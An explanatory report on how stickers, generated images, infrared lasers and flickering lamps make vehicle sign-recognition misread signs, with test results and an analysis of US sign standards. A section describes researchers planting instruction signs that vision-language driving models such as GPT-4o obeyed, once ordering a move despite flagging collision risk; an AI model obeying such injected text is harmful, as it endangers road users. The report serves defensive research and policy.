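# Designing roads and signs so that tampering does not mislead automated vehicles

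## How a vehicle learns the rules of a road, and who controls each source

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. They must obey the same traffic rules as everyone else, and they mostly learn those rules as people do, from signs, signals and painted markings. These are in public places, where anyone can peel, paint, twist, cover or steal them. Physical tampering means changing the road environment so that a vehicle misreads it, without touching the vehicle's computers.

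Attacks of this sort on sign-reading software first appeared in research papers in 2017, according to a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The problem involves the sign as well as the software, and the sign belongs to a road authority, the public body that installs and maintains a road's signs, signals and markings.

### From a town's decision to a vehicle's brakes

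When a town wants traffic to stop at the corner of two residential streets, the rule begins as law, typically a local ordinance. In the United States, the national standard for signs, signals and markings is the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2023). The manual defines a traffic control device as anything that uses color, shape, words, sound or touch mainly to give road users a regulatory, warning or guidance message. It requires a law, ordinance or regulation behind every regulatory device. It recommends basing the choice of device on an engineer's study or judgment, and it leaves the final decision to the agency in charge of the road. The rule is separate from the sign, and some rules need no sign. For example, a statutory speed limit can bind drivers on a block where nobody has posted it.

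A stop sign is a metal panel bolted to a post and covered in retroreflective sheeting, a film that sends headlight beams back toward the car so that the sign looks bright at night. The road authority is responsible for the sign's design, placement and upkeep, and nobody may put a traffic sign in the right-of-way without its authorization. Once authorized, contractors and utility companies may set up temporary signs around their works. On roads inside shopping centers, airports and similar sites, a private owner often has the road authority's duties.

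As a car approaches a sign, a camera behind the windshield takes a stream of images. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) software finds the signs in those images and identifies each one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer TSR. In the German benchmark that researchers usually use to evaluate TSR, the pictures of signs range from 250 by 250 pixels down to 15 by 15, as Pavlitska and colleagues note.

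*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the usual steps in sign-recognition software as acquiring an image, preprocessing it, detecting signs and classifying them. Detection finds where a sign is in the image, and classification identifies which sign it is. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to arrange these two steps. In a single-stage design, one neural network does both at once. This saves computation but works poorly with hundreds of sign types, so it suits driver assistance that needs only a few. In a two-stage design, one network crops out anything that looks like a sign and a second identifies it. The vehicle misses the sign if detection fails, and the software reports a different sign, such as a speed limit instead of a stop sign, if classification fails.

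Other sensors give little help in reading signs. Pavlitska and colleagues argue that lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, cannot correct a misread sign because traffic sign recognition depends on camera images alone. This is clearly true for speed limits, since the number is only printed on a flat plate. It may be slightly overstated for stop signs, because no other US sign is an octagon and a laser scan can in principle detect an outline.

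Once their software has detected a sign, many cars on sale store its type and position until they have passed it, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The vehicle may also compare the camera's answer with a stored map. The *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual describes a feature that relies mainly on cameras and is more accurate with the latest map data. In an older Model Y manual, Tesla warned that even the newest map omits some stop signs, and that the car may ignore an intersection if something blocks the camera's view of it. *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), from California's transportation department (Caltrans), includes both map data and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, which pass by radio between roadside equipment and a vehicle, among the inputs that a vehicle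 can combine with its own sensors.

The last step is planning, in which software turns "stop sign ahead" into braking. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 meters per second. If it slows at a gentle 3 meters per second squared, it needs v²/2a, or about 30 meters, to stop, so the earlier steps have to produce a correct reading before the car is 30 meters from the stop line. If the correct reading arrives at 10 meters, the car has to brake at about 9 meters per second squared, which is close to the limit of tires on dry asphalt.

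### Whether a human is watching

The consequences of misreading a stop sign depend a great deal on whether a human is also watching the road. The common vocabulary for this comes from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. It defines a "driving automation system" as hardware and software that performs part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, and grades such systems by how they divide the work with a human.

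| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over as necessary |
| 3 | Does all of the driving within set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all of the driving within set conditions, and brings itself to a safe state if something goes wrong | Rides as a passenger |
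| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and a system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS). The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the manufacturer designed it. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 0 on a side street and Level 2 on the highway. A speed-limit icon on the dashboard has no level because it only informs the driver.

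With driver assistance, the driver can still see a stop sign that the software misses, and brake. This protection is weaker if the driver first waits to see whether the car will slow by itself. If a car traveling at 30 mph has not begun to slow 30 meters from the stop line, the driver needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to react, which uses up 20 meters, and then about 13 more meters to stop under hard braking at 7 meters per second squared. The car ends up some 3 meters past the line. Supervision therefore works much less well for a driver who has come to rely on the feature than for one who was going to brake anyway. SAE International is firm that the driver who relies on the feature still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it.

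With an automated driving system (ADS), no human is required to supervise the driving. A Level 3 system asks its user to take over when it is about to leave its operating conditions or detects a failure that affects its driving. A misread stop sign often prompts no such request, because the system does not detect its mistake. At Levels 4 and 5, there may be no one in the vehicle. SAE International describes its division of roles as technical rather than legal, so a feature's level does not by itself determine who is liable for a crash.

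### Adversarial examples, and three kinds of tampering

Some tampering exploits a weakness in the neural networks that a vehicle uses for recognition. It relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong while a person still gets them right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a strong version in which attackers can make the model give any answer they choose, often with a very small change to the input. One possible explanation is that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

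In the notation of Yan and Yin (2025), *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, x₀ is the original image, y₀ its true label and f the model. In the textbook attack, the attacker looks for an altered image x̃ = x₀ + Δ that differs from the original by no more than a set limit ε, so ‖x̃ − x₀‖ ≤ ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x̃) ≠ y₀, for example if the model labels a stop sign as anything else. A targeted attack needs f(x̃) = yₜ for a particular wrong label yₜ, such as "speed limit 45". The simplest way to find x̃ is the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would increase the model's error g, then moves it by ε in that direction: x̃ = x₀ + ε·sign(∇g(x₀)). The attack happens while the model is in use and does not alter its training.

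An attacker at the roadside cannot adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera image, so attackers make a strong, visible change in one area instead of a faint change across the whole image. A sticker or printed pattern computed to make a model err in this way is called an adversarial patch. It has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. The attacker usually lacks the manufacturer's model, and so computes the patch against another model in the hope that it will fool both. Simpler methods may also work. NIST describes a case from the detection of fraudulent web pages, in which people got past a commercial detector with crude methods such as cropping and blurring. A road authority that prepared only for computed patches could therefore be unprepared for the tampering that actually occurs.

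The authority can classify tampering more usefully by how a person at the sign would interpret it. Some tampering misleads people as well as vehicles. If a thief takes a stop sign, or a prankster turns it to face the other street, drivers and cameras both miss the rule. Someone may also put up a convincing stop sign with no ordinance behind it. None of this requires an adversarial example, and a vehicle with a good map may handle a stolen sign better than a driver who is new to the neighborhood.

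A driver who sees a few black and white strips on a stop sign takes them for vandalism and stops. People also discount posters, odd shadows and patterns from a projector. Sato and colleagues point out that people can notice such changes and defend against them, at least in cars whose drivers have to stay alert. But Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early attack whose designers made the stickers look like ordinary graffiti, so a maintenance worker who sees one cannot tell by looking whether it will make a camera misread the sign.

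Human vision ends at a wavelength of roughly 760 nanometers, but the usual camera sensors in vehicles respond to infrared light from 780 to 1,000 nanometers, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026). Most commercial cameras have a filter that blocks this light. Some carmakers leave the filter out so that the camera works better at night, and then a patch of infrared light on a sign appears in the image as a purple or magenta stain. It is hard to establish how many cars this affects. Sato and colleagues believed in 2024 that Tesla's Model 3 cameras had no filter, and noted that manufacturers seldom publish such details. They also write that humans cannot react to an attack they cannot perceive. That is true of an inspector, who sees a clean sign and finds no trace once the light is off. It seems too strong for a supervising driver, who can still see an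 ordinary stop sign and brake for it, but has no hint that the car might not brake.

Researchers also classify attacks by their effect on the vehicle. A hiding attack makes the vehicle miss a real sign. An appearing attack makes it see a sign that is not there, which can cause sudden braking on an open road.

### Co-design, and who controls what

Both the sign and the software that reads it can be improved, but the two improvements may depend on each other. A special ink, for example, is useless if no camera can detect it. Co-design means changing the sign and the software together, which is difficult because different organizations control them. The road authority decides the sign's material, position and upkeep within the national standard. The manufacturer decides how the vehicle reads it. Under SAE International's scheme, the manufacturer also determines a feature's requirements, operating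 conditions and level of automation. A road authority worried about infrared light therefore cannot fit filters to passing cars, and a carmaker worried about stickers cannot remove them from signs.

| Source of the rule | Who controls it | What that party can change | What stays out of its hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Road authority, or the private owner on some sites | Material, position, cleaning, replacement | Which cameras look at the sign, and what software makes of it |
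| Stored map | Manufacturer or its map supplier | Coverage, frequency of updates, weight against the camera | The rule itself, and the day the authority changes it |
| V2I message | Road authority or its contractor sends it; the manufacturer decides whether the vehicle uses it | Content and timing on one side, reception on the other | For each, the other's half |
| Perception software | Manufacturer | Camera filters, training images, response to a doubtful reading | The condition of any sign |

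A manufacturer has more freedom than a road authority. It can exclude a district from its system's operating conditions if it distrusts the signs there. The road authority has to serve every vehicle on its roads, along with pedestrians and cyclists, and its signs stay in place for years, while software can change overnight. The authority also works under tighter rules. FHWA's manual has the force of federal regulation, and states with their own versions must update them to match within two years of a change. SAE International's standard is voluntary and does not specify how well a system must read a sign. FHWA accepts that authorities may aim traffic control devices at driving automation systems as well as at people. But the manual does not standardize digital infrastructure, as Caltrans notes in California's edition, so signs are the only source in the table for which it gives a full design.

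This split in control raises the questions of which changes to the road help, and who is liable when those changes fail or were never made. A new sign material or radio message has to work with vehicles that the road authority did not design, resist tampering by someone who knows about it, and leave human drivers no worse off. The person who put up the sticker is the obvious one to hold liable, but may be unknown or unable to pay. The injured person will then seek compensation from the authority that left the sticker in place, the manufacturer whose software misread the sign, and the vehicle's operator or its insurer, and each of them can blame a source in the table that someone else controls.

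## What tampering does to sign recognition in real cars

The best-known tampered sign is a real stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed the stickers to make a neural network classify it as a different sign they had chosen (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The network gave that classification in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car.

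The result covers classification, not detection. A few months later Lu and colleagues replied, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that the altered signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to detectors. Several technology sites had by then reported that stickers could confuse self-driving cars, but none of this research tested a car on sale to the public.

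### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran the missing test with four borrowed or rented cars of model years 2023 and 2024, which they drove past tampered signs on the roof of a parking structure. By agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four models they tested, only that the cars came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limits, and one recognizes both, so there were five functions to attack.

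Wang and colleagues tried hiding attacks from three published methods against each of the five functions. These were the 2018 sticker method and the methods of Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of these teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with the original researchers' advice. They computed the patterns against each of two publicly available models, then tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars. They drove each of the 30 combinations of function, method and model three times.

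The cars registered the untampered signs on every run. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the tampering made no difference on any run. In the other two, it succeeded on all three runs, both times against the same car's stop sign function. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the three original papers reported when patterns made for one research model were tried on another.

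Neither figure describes any particular car. Two of the six patterns hid a stop sign from the vulnerable car every time, while the other three cars never missed a sign. The transfer rates reported in the original papers were also a poor guide to which patterns would work. The 2022 method had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car, and the 2018 stickers, with the lowest rate, 18.9%, were one of the two patterns that worked.

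Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times. They argue that more runs would probably give the same answer, because the software has many chances to read the sign on each approach and no combination produced a mixed result. This is reasonable, but a pattern that works 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 apparent failures may be due to chance. They also estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every vehicle that the five brands sold, and the one Camry tested may not represent every Toyota.

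### What a stored sign does to the odds

One reason for the low success rate may be spatial memorization, in which a car stores the signs it has detected. Wang and colleagues tested for this by parking each car, showing it a sign for one or three seconds, and removing the sign. They waited up to a minute, then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present on every run. Ordinary object tracking, by comparison, typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

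When a car stores a sign after a single detection, real signs become harder to hide and false signs become easier to make appear. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success at every moment, which has probability pᵐ, because one correct detection stores the sign. Making a false sign appear requires at least one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With five moments and p at 50%, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time, and one that makes a sign appear succeeds 96.9% of the time. For an even chance of success over five moments, an attacker needs p of about 87% to hide a sign but only about 13% to make one appear.

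Researchers had usually reported the average share of video frames in which an attack worked, which would be 50% in both of these cases. Wang and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for storage. They divide the distance d over which a car can detect the sign into n segments and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to store it. The system-level success rate for hiding is then the product of fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) over all n segments, and the rate for appearing is derived similarly, using 1 − fᵢ. They applied this measure to the three hiding methods, using printed stop signs outdoors and research models. In one set of tests the attacker knew the model, and in the other the pattern was tested on six models it was not made for.

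| Hiding method | Frames hidden, known model | System-level success, known model | Frames hidden, transfer | System-level success, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Zhao and colleagues had also designed an appearing attack. It was weaker than their hiding attack when judged by frames but stronger by the new measure, scoring 87.6% against a known model and 64.2% when transferred to other models.

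The low numbers for hiding may be misleading because the formula treats the moments as independent, yet a car sees the same sticker in the same light throughout its approach. If a pattern either defeats a given model at every distance or never does, hiding succeeds as often as appearing. The rooftop results, in which every combination worked on all of its runs or none, fit this better than they fit independent trials. Storage also cannot fully explain the failures, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns and the one car that missed stop signs had it.

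The rooftop tests also took place at 5 mph, the limit in the parking structure. If a car needs one second to store a sign and can detect it from 30 meters, it gets about 13 chances to store it at 5 mph and just over two at 30 mph. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a pattern that succeeds half the time at each chance would practically never hide the sign at 5 mph, but would hide it about one time in five at 30 mph. The tests may therefore understate the danger at ordinary speeds.

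Finally, under this measure an attack fails if the car reads the sign at any point before passing it, even if that is too late for a comfortable stop. The 2018 stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from 20 to 30 meters away, but in only about a quarter of those taken from 10 to 15 meters. A car traveling at 30 mph that first reads a stop sign at 15 meters has to brake at about 6 meters per second squared, twice the gentle rate.

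### A false sign on the dashboard

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that production cars are more vulnerable to appearing attacks, as expected if these attacks are the easier kind. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like logos or street art but that sign-recognition software identifies as traffic signs.

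Ma and colleagues tested the attack on cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or off to one side. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a "Children Crossing" sign for another. They drove past the picture ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its stored signs. An observer in the back seat watched the dashboard and central screen and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared there. The overall success rate was 97%. They don't give the total number of runs, but 29 successes in 30 would match that rate.

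The 97% is based on icons shown on a screen, so it is not evidence that either car slowed down. The evidence on braking comes from a simulator, where a vehicle stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten trials and ignored those made by earlier methods. It detected the DiffSign picture from much farther away, which gave it time to react. A separate figure, 83.3%, is the average success rate in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting and types of sign.

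Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real traffic sign, and 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life. That 41% was higher than for most rival patterns, but a majority still found the picture odd. In another test with 100 people, they removed one feature at a time from the description given to the generator. Leaving out the word "STOP" hurt human recognition most, while the software depended more on shape and color. This difference helps explain how software can detect a stop sign in a picture that a driver takes for decoration.

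An appearing attack doesn't require access to a real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest that the picture could go on billboards, the backs of vehicles or even clothing, and a road authority controls few of these. They tested only two types of sign on production cars and acknowledge that other cars might respond differently.

### Light that people do not notice

Stickers and pictures are at least visible, and some attacks with light are not.

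Sato and colleagues used an infrared laser, which affects only cameras without an infrared filter. They tested four cameras, two of them automotive models, with research software rather than a production car's system. They counted any wrong answer or missed sign as an error. Indoors, a spot of light on the sign caused an error in every trial once they had tuned its size, strength and position. Outdoors, they drove a camera toward the sign at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, by day and by night, and the software made errors in at least 80.5% of the frames.

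These drives began 12 meters from the sign, well past the point where a car at 30 mph should start braking. The "day" condition was dim, at 982 lux, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny rooftop. The attack also often depended on knowing the software. When Sato and colleagues tuned the light for one stop sign classifier and tried it on classifiers of other designs, it worked in one case out of six. It worked in all six on speed limit signs, where the spot stands out better against white.

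A second method works on cameras that have filters. Most vehicle cameras record an image one row at a time, so a lamp that flickers faster than the eye can follow will light some rows more than others. People see an evenly lit sign, but the camera records colored stripes across it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a version called GhostStripe in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. They mounted an automotive camera behind a car's windshield, drove past a stop sign at about 10 km/h on partly cloudy days, and used a research classifier to read the images.

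Guo and colleagues' best-known figures, 94% and 97% of frames, come from the best runs of two different versions of their attack. The 94% version needs no access to the car. On average, it caused a misreading in 81.5% of frames when the researchers knew the classifier's internal workings and 73.4% when they did not. But the wrong answer kept changing, and the most common one appeared in only about half of the frames. A car might treat such unstable readings as a fault and hand control back to its driver. The 97% version makes the car read one chosen wrong sign, and it succeeded in about 83% of frames on average. It requires someone to clamp a sensor to the camera's power wire beforehand, so it involves tampering with the car as well as the road.

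GhostStripe works on one vehicle at a time, and the attacker has to tune it to that vehicle's camera. It also needs lamps and a range finder at the roadside, which an inspector could find even though the stripes are invisible. Bright sunlight weakens it. The yield sign resisted it better than the other signs, probably because of its distinctive triangular shape, a finding relevant to sign redesign.

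Both light attacks mostly replace one sign with another, and Wang and colleagues do not settle how storing sign readings affects this. A car that keeps its first reading relies on the view from far away, while one that updates its reading relies on the view from close up. With GhostStripe, the classifier misread 77.6% of frames when the sign first came into view and over 97% within 25 meters, so a car that kept its first reading would do somewhat better.

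### Roadside text as an instruction

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in words. It can read any writing in the scene, including writing unrelated to traffic rules, and researchers have found that it may treat that writing as a command.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. In a typical scene, the car is waiting while people use a crosswalk, and the correct action is to brake. They added a readable sign with a short instruction and counted how often the model chose the action the sign called for. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 81.8% of the images used to develop the signs and 81.9% of new images, against 2.1% of new images with no sign. InternVL, a model with publicly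 available weights, followed the sign in 51.3% of the new images, but it gave the same dangerous answer 33.1% of the time without one.

The researchers then printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot car parked in its way. Given photographs from the robot's camera, GPT-4o output a command to go forward 87.8% of the time when the sign was on the parked car and 92.5% when the sign was off to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. In one case, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still gave the command because the sign suggested that moving was safe. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

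These rates are for signs whose wording and colors the researchers chose by automated search. Some simple signs they tried by hand failed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. The researchers did not test a production car.

Telling a model to ignore all writing would not solve the problem, because some writing matters. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes errors of both kinds in edited photographs of real streets. A model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT", and in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. An added checking step corrected both answers, but two examples are too few to show how often it would work. Burbano and colleagues similarly note that a system that accepted instructions only from known sources would fail when a worker holds up a handwritten sign at a road closure.

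Text in a scene can cause trouble even if it isn't a command. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for too long, so its answer comes late and the car has less room to brake.

### From a misread sign to a crash

All of these results come from staged tests, mostly at low speed, and none shows that an adversarial pattern caused a real crash. The tests also leave out much of what happens between a wrong reading and a collision. Those on production cars recorded what the screen displayed. Guo and colleagues could not test how a car would act on a wrong reading, because the publicly available driving software they knew of responded to traffic lights but not to signs that its cameras read. Even after a wrong reading, an attentive driver might brake, or there might be no cross traffic.

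A real case could also be hard to recognize. A pattern of light leaves no trace on the sign, and a missed stop sign looks much the same in a crash report whether the cause was the pattern, a dirty lens or an ordinary software error. An investigator would need to test the car's software on the camera's images from the seconds before the crash.

The results are least informative about robotaxis, which can use lidar and detailed maps as well as cameras. Wang and colleagues put their signs on a roof where no map would list them, and for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition they found no evidence that the cars used anything but the camera to recognize signs. A robotaxi whose map lists a permanent stop sign could stop even if stickers hid the sign from its camera, and its lidar might still detect the sign's outline. None of these experiments tested such a vehicle, so their success rates do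 not apply to robotaxis. Extra sensors and maps do not prevent every kind of tampering, though, and people have trapped robotaxis with traffic cones.

Guo and colleagues suggest maps as a defense against GhostStripe, but warn that maps are expensive to build and update, may not cover rural areas, and may lag behind temporary changes. This lag matters most for appearing attacks, because a stop sign that isn't on the map could be a misleading picture or a real sign that a road crew put up that morning.

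## What sign standards allow a road authority to change

A road authority in the United States has to follow the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), now in its 11th edition, when it changes its signs to resist tampering. It can make some changes on its own engineer's judgment, but others need federal permission, and a new design may take years to reach ordinary roads.

### How the manual binds

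FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023), the manual's opening part, defines four headings that show how binding a provision is. A Standard is a requirement or prohibition, usually worded with "shall". Guidance is recommended practice ("should"), and an agency may depart from it if engineering judgment or a study supports the change. An Option gives permission ("may"), and Support is non-binding background information.

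In limited cases, a documented engineering study may justify deviating from a Standard at a specific location. This could help with an awkward intersection, but it probably would not let a city alter every stop sign because of a general worry about stickers.

FHWA prohibits any device that the manual has not adopted, unless the authority uses one of the procedures for official interpretations, experiments, changes or interim approvals. An authority therefore cannot assume that a device is allowed because the manual has no rule against it, and FHWA recommends asking first.

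A new edition of a sign standard applies to new and reconstructed devices. Older signs that do not comply can stay up until the authority replaces them during regular upgrades. If someone steals or wrecks one, the replacement normally has to comply, though an engineer may choose a copy of the old sign if a single new one among older signs would confuse drivers. Any redesigned sign would therefore spread slowly, and vehicles would have to read both versions for years.

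### The January 2026 deadline

The 11th edition took effect on January 18, 2024, and states had until January 18, 2026, to adopt it or update their own manuals. *State MUTCD Adoption* (2026), a list by the engineering consultancy Kittelson, shows that on June 4, 2026, 21 states used the national manual unchanged, 19 added a supplement (counting Nevada, which added one for signs), and 10, including California and Texas, published their own manuals.

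Kittelson describes the list as each state's intended status and warns that some states were still finalizing adoption, so it does not establish which states met the deadline. FHWA's own page, *MUTCDs & Traffic Control Devices Information by State*, still maps adoption of the 2009 edition. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) complained in *The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later* that the public could not find out which states conform. FHWA's division offices decide whether each state conforms, and NACTO thinks they may judge inconsistently.

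Texas issued its edition in November 2025. California's is dated the day of the deadline, and Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT, 2025) scheduled adoption for the same day. FHWA's finding is a separate step, so a state can publish on time and still be waiting for it. Caltrans (2025) sent its draft rules on automated vehicles to FHWA's California office for that finding about nine months before the deadline.

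### Part 5 and what it leaves out

Those rules are in Part 5, which is new in the 11th edition. An engineer at the Maryland Transportation Authority said in a 2024 presentation that the edition was the first US regulatory standard with guidance on preparing roads for automated vehicles. As Caltrans reproduces it, Part 5 is for agencies that choose to design devices with automated vehicles in mind. It does not oblige any agency to accommodate them.

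The manual does not cover digital infrastructure, and it sets no maintenance levels for traffic control devices or minimum pavement conditions. It does not specify the content of a V2I message or the format of an official speed limit database. Authorities can therefore experiment with these digital sources, but vehicle makers cannot expect different states to provide the same data.

Most of Part 5 is Guidance about consistency. Driving automation systems have trouble filling gaps when signs differ from place to place, so agencies should use the same devices in similar situations and remove those that no longer serve a purpose. For signs in particular, Wisconsin's edition lists four matters to consider:

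- making clear which lane or road a sign applies to, for example where parallel roads have different speed limits
- spreading information out to avoid clutter
- basing any special sign on standard design practice
- choosing a refresh rate for electronic signs that cameras can detect consistently

The last of these concerns LEDs that switch on and off too fast for people to notice. A camera with a short exposure may capture them while they are off and record a sign with part of its message missing. The flickering-lamp attack exploits a related difference between cameras and eyes, but the guidance covers only the authority's own equipment, not a lamp someone else brings to the roadside.

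Neither Wisconsin's nor Texas's version of Part 5 mentions tampering, vandalism or security. Both list reasons a machine might struggle with a device, such as worn signs, color perception and the contrast of markings, but all of them concern design, condition or inconsistent use. The closest provision is Guidance that agencies should have maintenance policies for finding damaged devices and fixing or replacing them "in a timely manner", with no number of days given. This would cover a stop sign with adversarial stickers if a worker recognized the stickers as damage. It would not cover a projected pattern or an infrared spot, because these leave the sign undamaged.

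The guidance on consistency may still help indirectly against tampering. If an authority always puts stop signs at the same height and on the same side, there is more reason to doubt one on the back of a van. However, nobody is required to build a check of sign position into vehicles, and the guidance on clutter does not cover billboards and shop fronts on private land.

### The rule that codes must be invisible

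Part 5 of FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) has only one Standard on signs. It covers scanning graphics, which the manual defines as graphics for machines to scan, such as bar codes and QR codes. If a sign carries them to support driving automation systems, they "shall not be visible to the human eye", and the sign must have "no apparent loss of resolution or recognition" for the road user. Wisconsin and Texas have adopted identical wording.

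The Standard rules out putting a QR code for passing cars to read in the corner of a stop sign, or adding a visible checkered border to help software find the sign. It does not prohibit inks or films that show up only at wavelengths people cannot see, as long as they do not dull the sign or blur its letters. A film that was transparent by day but left a gray patch under headlights would presumably fail, since drivers would see it.

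The Standard does not specify a wavelength, a data format or a test of invisibility, and it does not require protection against copying or forgery. Two neighboring states could both comply with codes that no single vehicle could read, and a code that anyone could reproduce at home would also comply. The invisibility requirement protects human drivers from cluttered signs, but it also means that an inspector without a suitable reader cannot tell whether a code is present, damaged or false.

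The manual is less clear about whether it permits invisible codes on ordinary signs. Part 5 regulates them "when" an agency uses them, which implies that an agency may. But the general chapter on signs prohibits any sign from having scanning graphics "for the purpose of obtaining information", unless the manual provides otherwise for a specific sign or an exception applies. The exception covers signs meant to be viewed only by pedestrians, people in parked vehicles and driving automation systems, if the signs face away from drivers or drivers cannot readily see them.

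That exception raises a second question, because it would seem to allow a visible code on a panel that drivers cannot readily see but a vehicle's side camera can. Part 5 requires codes "of any type" that support driving automation to be invisible, and it has no exception for such panels. Under the cautious reading, an invisible code on a normal sign is acceptable, but a visible code meant for vehicles is not, whichever way it faces. FHWA could settle both questions with an official interpretation, which an authority would be wise to request before buying thousands of signs.

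FHWA has separate rules for the inventory and maintenance codes that a road authority uses for its own records. Visible codes may go on the back of a sign, or on the front if they are small and fit within the border or a strip along the bottom edge. On a sign with no border, the code can be at most 1.75 inches high and must sit within 2 inches of the edge. A worker could scan one to check that the right sign is on the right post. FHWA's manual rarely addresses tampering, but it does allow anti-vandalism stickers on the back of a sign.

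### What is fixed on the face

Sign standards leave little room to change a sign's visible design. Only a STOP sign may be an octagon, and only a YIELD sign may be a triangle pointing down. Authorities have to use the specified shapes and colors, and they may not trim a sign to fit a narrow space. Colors have to be uniform across a sign's face, so an authority could not print a gradient or textured background to make a sign harder to attack, even if drivers would barely notice it.

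| Change to a sign | Can an authority make it without a federal experiment? |
|---|---|
| Larger size | Yes, and the manual recommends it where drivers need greater legibility or emphasis |
| Fluorescent red in place of standard red | Yes, in the approved version |
| Border width or layout of words | Yes, for minor modifications |
| New wording for a local regulation or hazard | Yes, in the standard shape and color for that type of sign |
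| New symbol or unassigned color | No |
| Gradient across the background | No |
| New shape for an existing sign | No |
| Visible code for vehicles on a sign facing drivers | No |
| Invisible code | Probably, under Part 5's conditions |

The fixed shapes already provide some defense. The manual reserves the triangular outline for the yield sign, and that outline probably helped the sign resist the flickering lamp. Speed limit signs share the rectangle with other regulatory signs, guide signs and some warning signs, so a camera has to rely on the words and digits. An authority cannot fix this by giving speed limit signs their own shape.

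Uniformity also helps attackers. Every stop sign in the country looks nearly the same, so someone who computes a patch that works on one can use it on any other. But varying the design from town to town would make signs harder to read for people and for software trained on the standard design. The manual's choice of uniformity seems right for now, because drivers read signs every day and no experiment has linked an adversarial patch to a real crash.

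### Permission to experiment

An authority that wants to go beyond the table's permitted changes can ask FHWA for permission to experiment. Only the body responsible for the road can apply, so a carmaker or sign manufacturer needs a willing city, state, toll operator or private road owner. Several authorities can apply jointly for one experiment. The federal procedure requires, among other things:

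1. a statement of the problem, and a hypothesis
2. an explanation of how the device departs from the manual, and any evidence from its development
3. locations, dates, and control sites or a reason for having none
4. an evaluation plan that produces quantitative data
5. progress reports every six months, and a final report within three months of the end
6. a promise to restore the site within three months, and to stop early if safety problems appear

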